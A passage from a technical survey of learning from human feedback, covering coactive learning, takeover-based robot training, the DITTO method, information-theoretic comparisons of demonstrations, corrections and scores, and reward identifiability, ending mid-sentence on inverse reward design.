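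Coactive learning is the special case in which the user's output gets a pseudo-loss of 0 and every other output gets 1. To train on this, the learner replaces it with a smooth upper limit,

$$1+w\cdot\bigl(\varphi(x_t,y_t)-\varphi(x_t,\bar y_t)\bigr)$$

where $y_t$ is the system's output and $\bar y_t$ the user's. One step of gradient descent on this is the preference perceptron's update. The proof doesn't carry over as neatly. Here the assumption of an almost perfect fit fails, and the general bound becomes too weak to be useful, so Schmittle and colleagues fall back on Shivaswamy and Joachims's own argument.

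The experiments used a simulated model car and three programs as teachers, each set up with different preferences, such as keeping away from stairs and to the right of the path. Showing the desired action required the fewest corrections with all three teachers. Neither comparisons nor spoken-style hints consistently required fewer corrections than the other. A teacher that corrected only large errors made fewer corrections, but the car ended up behaving worse because it stopped learning once its errors were too small to be corrected.

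### Takeovers in a large robot policy

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, uses takeovers to train a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025), by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, describes training such a model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and then from demonstrations of the particular task. The robots then practised. In some attempts, an expert operator watched and took over when necessary. People marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

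A policy that imitated all this data would also imitate the robot's failures. Amin and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If it predicts 1,000 steps at one moment and 930 after 50 more steps, the robot has gained 20 steps on the first prediction. The system labels actions whose gain exceeds a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input, so it can learn from bad attempts too. When the policy controls the robot, it receives the label "positive" to keep it from repeating those attempts.

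Takeovers bypass this test. The system labels every operator action "positive", on the assumption that experts always correct well. That assumption is strong, since many corrections in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues scored no better than the robot's own action, although the participants were not described as experts.

The table compares each final model with the same model before practice. *Throughput* means the number of successful completions per hour.

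| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput about doubled |

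These are large gains on tasks that people would pay for, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the takeovers, because Amin and colleagues never trained a model on the same practice with the takeovers left out. The T-shirt task improved without any takeovers. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without takeovers, but their appendix lists 658 takeover attempts for it.

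Amin and colleagues are cautious about takeovers because taking control in the middle of a task is disruptive, and even experts do it with uneven quality. An operator can rescue a dropped cup but can't easily make a motion slightly faster. They therefore use takeovers to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and leave the finer details to practice. They used none for T-shirts because the robot had become almost as fast as the operators, which made it hard to step in.

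### A few texts ranked above the model's own

A language model also meets situations of its own making, because each word it writes becomes part of the text that it continues. Yet few users would label a model's drafts round after round, as DAgger requires. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, avoid this by assuming what the user would answer. Their method, *DITTO*, treats a handful of texts by the user as better than anything the model writes:

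1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have the current model write several texts for each demonstration's prompt.
3. Form pairs in which the demonstration beats the model's text. Add some in which a later version of the model beats an earlier one.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, and return to step 2.

Seven demonstrations with ten samples each give 70 pairs per round. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare demonstrations with the current model's texts, 20% compare demonstrations with texts by earlier versions, and 10% compare texts by different versions of the model.

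SFT on four of Lena's emails would make her phrases more likely, but those emails can't show that she dislikes "I hope this email finds you well". When the model writes that phrase, DITTO uses the model's text as the losing example in a pair, which makes the phrase less likely. Shaikh and colleagues found that clichés like this one distinguished GPT-4's emails from those of models trained with DITTO.

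They first tested the method on texts by 20 real authors, using seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the other methods.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the author's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B with the author's texts in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
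| Mistral 7B, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's lead over GPT-4 on emails and blog posts was not statistically significant, but its other leads were. Its win rate on emails and blog posts dropped from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its texts at the start instead of writing new ones during training. As with DAgger, learning from the current policy's mistakes helps because the first policy's mistakes soon go out of date.

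In the user study, sixteen participants, many of them doctoral students, each wrote two emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and many did, changing nearly half of it on average, so many of these demonstrations were heavy edits. Each participant then made 20 blind comparisons between emails generated for two new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5% and GPT-4 with the participant's emails in its prompt 51.6%. GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined won 46.9%, so these experienced users conveyed what they wanted better through examples than by describing it.

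Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with pairwise preferences. One person gave four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of texts by the untrained model. DPO on those 500 pairs didn't bring the model any closer to DITTO's result. Both texts in a pair were usually so unlike what the person wanted that the choice between them hardly mattered. Pairs from a model that had already trained on the demonstrations were more useful, but even 500 of them weren't enough to match DITTO. The person was one of the paper's authors, so this single case doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

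Adding demonstrations had diminishing returns. Performance rose by 11.9% from one demonstration to three, and by only a few more points from three to seven. Misra and colleagues got their best summaries by training on simulated edits with a similar mixture of SFT and DPO, so the combination may also be useful for feedback other than full demonstrations.

### When the teacher is a poor model

Some people know what they want done but can't do it with the equipment they have. Schmittle and colleagues cite a study in which people assembled parts by hand and then by guiding a robot arm. Their skill by hand was hardly related to their skill with the arm. A clumsy demonstration through the arm is therefore weak evidence of how the person would do the job. They may still be able to push the arm in a better direction, or to recognise the better of two attempts, which is often easier than performing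 the task.

Other teachers can do the task, but not as well as the learner soon will. Cloning gives the learner no way to surpass them, because its guarantees compare the learner with the teacher, not with the best policy. On the T-shirt task, training on good demonstrations produced a robot that was reliable but slow. Amin and colleagues made it faster by labelling only about 10% of its actions "positive", so that it learned from the moments when it worked fastest.

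DITTO has a similar difficulty. Shaikh and colleagues prove that their model can surpass its teacher under a certain condition. With $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy, $\pi^*$ for the best one and *r* for the user's reward, the condition is

$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[r]>\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *J* is the average reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, α is the weight of that penalty, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. By the definition of *J*, this inequality is equivalent to the trained policy earning more reward than the demonstrations. The result therefore describes how close to the best policy the model must get, but doesn't show that training will get it there. The training data also makes this harder, because DITTO marks Lena's email as the winner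 even once the model writes a better one.

Even an excellent teacher has habits that don't matter. A driver may tap the brakes on an empty straight, and each time a cloned policy fails to copy this, the training loss rises as much as if it had missed a bend. If she taps them only on some laps, her behaviour looks random to the learner, and random behaviour brought back the dependence on the square of the task length in the analysis by Foster and colleagues. Judging actions by their results helps somewhat. The second network in Physical Intelligence's system should give a habit a lower score if it wastes time, but not when an operator shows it during a takeover, because those actions are always labelled "positive".

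With so few texts, DITTO can also change more than a model's style. Some of the trained models refused to write programs and answered "I have no idea how to write code". Shaikh and colleagues describe this as forgetting general skills. They fixed this by storing what the model had learned from the user in a separate add-on and switching that add-on off for requests unrelated to her writing.

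## How much more efficiently showing conveys the target than scoring

In Shaikh and colleagues' test, four demonstrations improved a model more than 500 comparisons did. Tucker and colleagues also got better results from a simulated expert's improved texts than from the same number of comparisons. Showing worked better in both cases, but these results don't establish how large its advantage should be or what it depends on. A useful starting point is an example with few enough possible responses to count.

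### Counting bits in a draft with three features

Suppose that emails differ only in three yes/no features: whether they give an exact date, whether they give a reason, and whether they open with a pleasantry. That makes eight kinds of email. Lena wants one of them, and the assistant considers all eight equally likely, so it lacks log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the target. It writes a draft, and her response *M* gives it

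$$I=H(M)-H(M\mid T)$$

bits about the target *T*. *H*(*M*) is the entropy of her response, the average of log₂(1/*p*) over everything she might do, where *p* is the probability of each response. It measures how unsure the assistant is beforehand. *H*(*M* | *T*) is the part of this uncertainty that has nothing to do with the target, for instance because she picks at random which fault to fix.

- *Pass/fail mark.* The draft is exactly right with probability 1/8. The mark therefore carries ⅛ × 3 + ⅞ × log₂(8/7) = 0.54 bits. The assistant expected a fail anyway, so it usually learns little.
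- *Comparison.* This carries at most 1 bit. It reaches this limit if the two drafts differ in one feature, because Lena's choice then settles that feature.
- *One fix.* Lena picks one wrong feature at random and corrects it. With probability 1/8 nothing is wrong and she changes nothing, and she changes each of the three features with probability 7/24. The entropy of her response is 1.93 bits. Chance accounts for some of it: 1 bit when two features are wrong (probability 3/8) and 1.58 bits when all three are (probability 1/8), or 0.57 on average. That leaves 1.36 bits about the target.
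- *Count of correct features.* The counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives 1.81 bits.
- *Full rewrite.* Lena's text shows all three features, so it carries all 3 bits.

The same calculation works for any number of features *d*. The table also gives the average number of responses the assistant needs to identify the target if it chooses its drafts sensibly and applies every fix.

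| Feedback | Bits, 3 features | Responses needed, 3 features | Bits, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail mark | 0.54 | 4.4 | 0.00002 |
| Comparison | at most 1 | 3 | at most 1 |
| One fix | 1.36 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| Count of correct features | 1.81 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Full rewrite | 3 | 1 | 20 |

A full rewrite always carries *d* bits. The count and the single fix each have *d* + 1 possible values, so neither can carry more than log₂(*d* + 1) bits, or 4.4 bits with 20 features. The single fix carries far less than this, because the assistant learns little from it beyond the value of the one feature that Lena changed. The advantage of showing over scoring therefore depends on how much the teacher shows. A precise score can convey more than a minimal correction, and in this example the difference grows with the number of features.

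The example favors scores in two ways. Lena has to count the correct features without error, but real people use rating scales inconsistently. The assistant also knows in advance which features matter. If Lena cares about a feature the assistant has never considered, her edit can show it, while a lower score can only suggest that something is missing.

### Learning from "right" or "wrong"

Theorists have studied the extreme case, in which the learner is told only whether its answer was right. Their standard problem is *online multiclass classification*. In each round, the learner sees an example, such as a photograph, and gives it one of *k* labels. With *full information*, it then sees the correct label, which corresponds to a complete correction, while with *bandit feedback* it learns only whether its label was right.

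The difference comes from how many candidate rules the learner can eliminate after each mistake. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate rules is always right, that there are 10 labels, and that the learner always chooses the most common prediction among the remaining rules. If it sees the correct label after a mistake, it can discard every rule that predicted another label. That is at least half of the remaining rules, because the correct label wasn't the most common prediction. After nine such mistakes, only the right rule can remain. If the learner finds out only that its label was wrong, it can discard just the rules that predicted that label, which may be as few as a tenth of those remaining, so it can make up to 49 mistakes.

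Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compare learners that are shown the right label after each guess with learners that are told only whether the guess was right. They define the price as the number of mistakes the best learner of the second kind makes, divided by the number the best learner of the first kind makes. With *k* labels, if some rule in the learner's set is always right, the price is at most 8*k* log *k* for any set of rules, including many infinite ones. The price is at least (*k* − 1)/2 when every possible labelling is a candidate rule, so that no example helps with any other. With 100 labels, for instance, a learner that is shown the answer makes at most one mistake on each new photograph, while a learner told only whether it was right has to try the labels one by one and makes 49.5 wrong guesses on average.

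If no rule is perfect, both learners make more mistakes, and the factor between them falls to about the square root of *k*. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) traces the first bound of order *k* log *k* to 1999 work by Auer and Long, and proves a similar result for learners that sometimes guess at random.

These results count mistakes and ignore computing time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a fast algorithm, the *Banditron*, which Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari proposed in 2008. It is a perceptron that keeps one set of weights for each label. It usually predicts the label with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks a label at random, because a correct guess is the only way to find out the true label. With 10 labels and 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is 0.1, so the algorithm guesses at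 random in about a tenth of its rounds. Over *n* rounds, its guaranteed regret grows like $n^{2/3}$, compared with √*n* for a perceptron that sees the labels. Over a million rounds that is 10,000 against 1,000, leaving out constants. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) reports that Kakade and his co-authors left open whether any fast algorithm could match the slow ones, and it takes only a step towards an answer.

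Withholding the answer sometimes costs little. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, consider any finite set *H* of rules, of which none has to be perfect. If each example has one correct label, or at most a few, the best achievable total regret over *T* rounds is of order

$$\min\bigl\{\,|H|+\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{kT\log|H|}\,\bigr\}$$

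up to logarithmic factors. Take 10,000 labels and a million rounds, and ignore constants and logarithms. With 1,000 rules, the regret is about 2,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner that sees the answers. With a million rules, it is about 100,000. The number of labels stops mattering when there are few rules, because the learner only has to find out which rule is right, and it can carry that knowledge from one example to the next.

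If we treat every possible email as a label, nobody could teach an assistant to write from pass/fail marks alone. An assistant that already writes well and only has to learn which of a few styles Lena likes is much closer to the case with few rules. Improved outputs avoid the problem differently, because the regret bound for coactive learning doesn't contain the number of possible outputs.

### Bits per attempt in language-model training

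Engineers do train language models on pass/fail marks, often for mathematics problems where a program can check the answer. They mostly use *policy gradients*. The model writes a complete answer *y*, called an episode, and the training step changes its weights in the direction

$$A\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number *t* and the *advantage* *A* is the answer's score minus the average score of other attempts at the same problem. If *A* is positive, every token in the answer becomes more likely. SFT uses almost the same formula, but with *A* = 1 and tokens that the teacher wrote. Under policy gradients, the model wrote the tokens itself, so everything it learns about the target has to come through the single number *A*.

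*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that an episode of supervised learning provides information in proportion to its number of tokens, while an episode of policy-gradient training provides a roughly constant amount, however long the answer is. In the company's experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the training run supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which would be 5.3 million bits at the same rate.

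Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information from supervised training at about 3 bits per token of text. It checks this against a rough estimate of GPT-4's size, which works out to about 3 bits of storage per token of training data. At that rate, a teacher's correct answer of 1,000 tokens would carry about 3,000 bits, compared with one bit for a right-or-wrong mark.

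If marks supply so little information, a very small set of weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with *LoRA*, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The smallest version, with 3 million weights added to a model of 8 billion, learned mathematics from automatic marks as well as a model whose weights could all change. In supervised training on large datasets, however, small sets of added weights reached their capacity and learning slowed down. This fits the argument, although small additions might also have been enough because the required change in behaviour was small, regardless of the type of feedback.

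A mark supplies at most one bit per attempt, and only when the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a mark carries 0.08 bits, so 320,000 attempts would supply about 26,000 bits. The one-bit maximum also assumes one mark for the whole answer, so a teacher who marks every sentence sends more information.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports that 60 small training runs confirmed the predicted gap. The task was to memorise a random number between 1 and *N*. The post describes the weaker feedback both as "right or wrong" and as "too high or too low", but the second conveys much more. With 1,000 numbers, finding the target takes about 500 guesses on average with "right or wrong" feedback, and at most ten with "too high or too low", because a good guess halves the range each time. Both responses are brief, but the second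 is close to a correction because it gives the direction of the error.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues, in a post labelled as speculative, that counting bits is misleading. Policy-gradient training can turn a model that barely manages a task into one that does it almost perfectly within a few hundred or thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. The post suggests this is because each mark is about success at the task, while most of the bits in a text are about incidental things, such as Lena's choice of "reach you" over "arrive". SFT trains on that choice as hard as it trains on the date.

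The same post observes that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though it trains on every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those answers too, so they add no information about the target except that they passed. Neither method has a teacher's text to learn from. Ten steps also involve many more than ten marks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so ten steps used over 5,000 marks.

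The author still accepts part of the original argument. A few well-chosen bits of information are enough only if the model is already close to the target, and they couldn't teach it a language from scratch. If the model almost never succeeds, it needs examples first. The post's argument also depends on the score measuring exactly what people want.

### Equal amounts of different feedback

Metz and colleagues compared types of feedback in ten simulated tasks, six with walking or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with cars. Programs produced 10,000 items of each type, mostly about stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long. For a correction, an expert program redid the stretch from the learner's starting situation, and the researchers kept the result only if it scored higher. They also included *descriptive feedback*, which gives a value to a group of similar situations and actions.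 They trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then used that model's predictions to train an agent.

No feedback type was best in every task. Descriptions generally led to the best agents, but demonstrations did best for the swimming body. Types other than comparisons matched or beat comparisons in most tasks. But when the experimenters reduced the number of items, comparisons lost less performance than ratings and descriptions did. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because the experimenters had used the full dataset to set the rating scale and the groups.

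These results provide no evidence that a correction is worth many comparisons. One likely reason is that the reward model received corrections in the same format as comparisons, so training didn't use the content of the expert's changes. Reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations also agreed less with the true reward than the others, although low agreement didn't always lead to a poor agent. In a preliminary trial with one task, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone.

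When Metz and colleagues added noise to the feedback, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that the noise stopped the model from relying on pairs that were nearly equal. They encourage studies with people to find out how much noise each type of feedback really has.

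Comparisons also have an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of items. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers everything that a teacher could ever convey with each type of feedback. With linear rewards, a correction from the robot's path $\xi_R$ to a better path $\xi_{\text{corr}}$ tells the learner that

$$w\cdot\bigl(\Phi(\xi_{\text{corr}})-\Phi(\xi_R)\bigr)\ge 0$$

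and both paths start from the same state. The same is true of a demonstration and the alternatives that the teacher passed over. A comparison can involve any two paths. The paper proves that the set of reward functions consistent with all possible comparisons is strictly smaller than the set consistent with all possible corrections or demonstrations.

For example, corrections can teach a household robot which path is best from the kitchen and which is best from the garden. They can't show whether breaking a cup in the kitchen is worse than trampling the flowers, because no path from either starting point allows both. This matters only when the robot has to carry cups through the garden. The result is compatible with the earlier rug example, where one demonstration ruled out more than one comparison did, because that example involved only one of each.

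### What the teacher's time buys

Most of these experiments count items of feedback, although some items take people much longer than others. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, to improve a program's German translations of English talks. Each person corrected the translations of 100 sentences, only marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a final 100.

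Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and the difference was 42 seconds in a statistical model of the editing times. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. These ratios of 5 and 20 are large, but well below the "several orders of magnitude" in the paper's conclusion.

The learner handled corrections by SFT. For markings, it maximised

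$$\sum_t\delta_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

over its own translations, with $\delta_t$ = 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. This resembles the policy-gradient formula, except that each word has its own score.

The next table gives the results for new sentences. *TER* measures how much editing the output needs to match an independent translator's version, so lower is better. *METEOR* measures the output's similarity to that same version, so higher is better.

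| Training data | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| Corrections of 1,035 sentences | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| Corrections of a fifth as many | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Markings of 1,042 sentences | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, calculated from the corrections | 57.4 | 44.7 |

For the same number of sentences, corrections were slightly better than markings on one measure and no better on the other. When the markings were compared with a fifth of the corrections, which took roughly the same amount of work, markings were better on TER and equal on METEOR. When Kreutzer and colleagues varied the amount of training data, markings became more efficient after about 5.5 hours of total annotation. With less data, the results varied a lot.

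Three people also compared a sample of translations with those from the model before this training. They preferred 49% of the translations from the model trained on corrections and 43% of those from the model trained on markings. All of these differences are small, and random markings produced over a third of the improvement, so some of the gain came simply from further training on sentences from the talks.

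In the example with yes/no features, marking every wrong feature would give the learner as much information as a full rewrite, since a wrong "yes" can only become a "no". But marking a word as wrong leaves thousands of alternatives. The markings probably worked well anyway because the program could already write German, and its second choice of word was often good.

The last row of the table fits worst with the idea that corrections convey more than scores. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each correction to a single number, based on how many words the annotator had changed, and trained the model on its own translations, weighting each by its number. This model did as well as the model trained on the corrected text. However, the scores were unusually precise because they came from corrections, and the study doesn't include scores that people gave directly.

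Corrections and markings had different faults. When correcting, annotators changed more than twice as many words as they marked when marking, and they often rewrote sentences that were already fine. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting. However, they couldn't mark a missing word or a wrong word order. Annotators also agreed with one another more when correcting, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.20 when marking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

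In the final part, the annotators chose to mark rather than correct 62% of the sentences, though 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Many corrected a sentence when words were missing or in the wrong order, and marked it when they would have had to look up a better word. An interface that lets people choose can therefore save time without losing the corrections that only people can make.

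### Judging without being able to produce

The translators could have done the whole task themselves, but often the teacher can't. Lena may be unable to write a program that adds up her survey responses, but she can check its totals against a few she has worked out by hand. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this difference a *generation-verification gap* and use it to explain why reinforcement learning often beats methods that learn directly from recorded data.

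The success of reinforcement learning is puzzling because it can't add information about people's preferences. By the data processing inequality, the reward model in RLHF can contain no more of this information than the data did, and the policy's own attempts add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reward model and the policy come from equivalent families of functions and training is exact, RLHF's two-stage procedure produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences. Yet the two-stage procedure works better in several published comparisons.

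Their explanation is that learning to judge outputs is easier than learning to produce them. Suppose Lena's preferences come down to "give the exact date and stay under 60 words". A reward model can learn this rule from a few comparisons. Learning to write such emails directly is harder, because the learner has to work out from her preferences how to choose every word. Once it has the rule, it can limit its search to policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies. This search uses computing time instead of further feedback.

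Swamy and colleagues tested this and rival explanations by training language models to summarise posts, using a published dataset of human preferences. They used the same training algorithm, DPO, in both procedures, so any difference had to come from the reward model and the new samples. They found evidence against explanations based only on better regularisation, easier optimisation, or a wider range of data for the reward model. They describe the generation-verification gap as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If it is right, the benefit should shrink when checking an output is as hard as producing it.

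An edit supplies a pair of texts with the better one marked, so it can train a reward model, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with professional writers' edits. A learner can therefore use the same edit both as an example and as evidence for a simple rule.

Another theorem in the same paper limits what a learner gains by comparing demonstrations with its own outputs, as DITTO does. *SPIN*, an earlier method, also prefers demonstrations to the model's own samples. With a linear loss, its training step is on average identical to that of SFT. The samples contribute nothing because a model's probabilities always sum to 1, which implies

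$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr]=0.$$

Lowering the probability of everything the model writes by the same amount has no overall effect. DITTO uses DPO's logistic loss, which gives some pairs more weight than others, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its advantage over SFT must come from differences such as this unequal weighting, since the model's samples contain no new information about the user.

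Scores can also make a learner better than its teacher. A learner that copies Lena's emails can at best write as well as she does, whereas a judge giving scores only has to recognise a better email when the learner produces one. Coactive learning can also surpass the teacher, but only on features that her edits change in the right direction.

The last advantage of scores is that they take little human time when a program supplies them. Writing an answer for each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, at one minute each, would have taken one person about 50 years. A program that checks answers can mark the same number with no human time beyond writing the problems and the checker, so it matters little that each attempt yields only one bit. No such program exists for most of what Lena wants from an email, and a crude substitute, such as counting her edits, can reward the wrong thing.

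### Conditions that favour each

In the three-feature example, scoring can be more efficient than showing once the teacher's time is included. A full rewrite carries 1.7 times as many bits as an exact count of the correct features, so the count is the better use of Lena's time if the rewrite takes more than 1.7 times as long. With 20 features, the rewrite is the better use of her time until it takes about six times as long. Showing therefore has the greatest advantage when the output has many separate features and the teacher fixes several at once. Users who would edit the text anyway are a special case, because giving the feedback takes them no extra work.

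Showing also works better than scoring when the learner rarely succeeds by itself. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 learns almost nothing from another failing score, and little more from a comparison of two bad drafts. One good example can improve it enough for scores and comparisons to become informative. But Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when the teacher is unreliable.

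Scores and comparisons are better once the model produces good outputs often enough to be worth sorting, particularly if the teacher can recognise a good output but can't improve on it. They are also better when a trustworthy program can do the judging, or when the learner must compare outcomes that never arise from the same starting point. If a person has to give the scores, marking the faulty parts is probably worth the small extra effort, because a single number for the whole output leaves the learner to work out which part was wrong.

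## What a correction exposes about the intended policy and its author

When Lena changes "by a few days" to "until Tuesday", the assistant learns what this email should say, but the edit doesn't determine how to generalise to other emails. A preference perceptron would raise its weight on exact dates everywhere. CIPHER would store a phrase such as "precise about dates" and retrieve it for similar requests. A fine-tuned model would make such wording more likely in similar contexts, though nobody chose how similarity is measured. All three would get this email right, but they might produce different wording for a note telling a friend that Lena will be back from holiday "in a few days". Whether that note should give an exact date depends on why she wanted one in the first email.

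### Two purposes behind one route

A courier drives parcels from a depot to a customer. The left road takes 10 minutes and the right road 15, and he always takes the left. Perhaps he only wants to be quick. Or perhaps his firm has promised the people who live on the right road that its vans will stay away. If each minute costs 1 and a failed delivery costs 40, the two purposes correspond to these rewards:

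| Purpose | Left road | Right road | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −10 | −15 | −40 |
| Keeping the promise | −10 | −100 | −40 |

As long as both roads are open, the best choice is the same under either reward, so a learner could watch a perfect courier for years without finding out which reward he has. If the left road closes, a courier who cares about speed takes the right road, and one who cares about the promise phones the customer and stays at the depot. A learner that guessed the wrong reward will make its first mistake then.

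Correcting the learner doesn't necessarily show which reward is correct. If it tries the right-hand road and the dispatcher redirects it to the left-hand one, she has shown that the left-hand road is better, which is true under both rewards. Scores for all three options would identify the correct reward, because −15 and −100 are easy to tell apart. But one of those scores is for a road the learner never takes, so it would have to drive there or ask about the road in advance.

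### What unlimited data would identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of this ambiguity remains if the learner has unlimited data. It describes the remaining ambiguity as the set of changes to a reward function that would leave the data unchanged.

The best-known change is *potential shaping*. It gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the difference in potential to the reward for each step:

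$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here *a* is the action, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is the discount, the factor a reward is multiplied by for each step it is delayed. Suppose the left road crosses a bridge, γ is 0.9, and the bridge has a potential of 20 while everywhere else has 0. Driving onto the bridge then adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the reward. Driving off it subtracts 20, which is discounted to 0.9 × 20 = 18 as valued from the depot because it happens a step later. The two cancel, so the courier behaves as before, although his reward now appears to include a preference for bridges.

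Potential shaping is harmless if the learner only needs to act well, because it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, including one with the left road closed. The confusion between speed and the promise is a different kind of ambiguity, and it matters even then.

Skalse and colleagues find that the kinds of data differ in what they leave open:

| Unlimited data | What the learner still can't determine |
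|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect teacher | Anything that leaves the best actions the same, such as whether the courier cares about speed or the promise |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational teacher with a known β | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| The exact score of every possible trajectory from start to finish | Potential shaping that gives starting points a potential of zero, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
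| How often the teacher prefers each trajectory to each other one, with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping that gives all starting points the same potential, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| The same for any two fragments of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |

An imperfect teacher therefore reveals more than a perfect one. If β is 0.2, a courier who cares about speed takes the right-hand road on 27% of his trips, because it is only 5 minutes worse, while one who cares about the promise almost never takes it. How often a courier makes each mistake shows how much worse that alternative is, which can't be learned from a courier who makes none. Likewise, comparisons from a teacher who never errs give only an order of preference, which may not be enough to choose a route. A learner who knows only that 5 minutes is better than 10, and 10 better than 30, can't tell whether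 to take a reliable 10-minute route or a shortcut that usually takes 5 minutes but sometimes 30.

The second row of the table contains a less obvious problem. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a traffic jam on the left-hand road. One reward function gives −10 for taking that road, whether or not it is jammed. Another gives 0 if the road is clear and −100 if it is jammed, which also averages −10. Watching the courier can't distinguish the two functions, however long we watch and even if he makes mistakes. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to one in two, the left-hand road averages −50 under the second function, and the right-hand road becomes the better choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the chances of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average value. The proof requires that the reward can vary with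 an action's outcome, and the result doesn't apply to exact scores for whole trips.

Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps, and that data from several environments could close some of them. These results don't cover corrections as a separate kind of data, but they indirectly suggest a practical advantage of corrections, which people can keep making as conditions change. A dispatcher who corrects the learner every working day will sooner or later do so on a day when the left road is closed.

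All of this assumes that the learner has the right model of the teacher, but Skalse and colleagues point out that people are rarely perfect or Boltzmann-rational. A courier who avoids the right road out of habit would look exactly like one who avoids it to keep a promise.

### A written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

Instead of giving demonstrations, the firm could write a reward function, such as −1 for every minute. A learner that takes this function literally will use the right road when the left one closes, even if the engineer who wrote it forgot the promise because the left road was open in all her tests.

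Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as an observation about what its designer wants, made with particular situations in mind. They assume that she is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she was considering:

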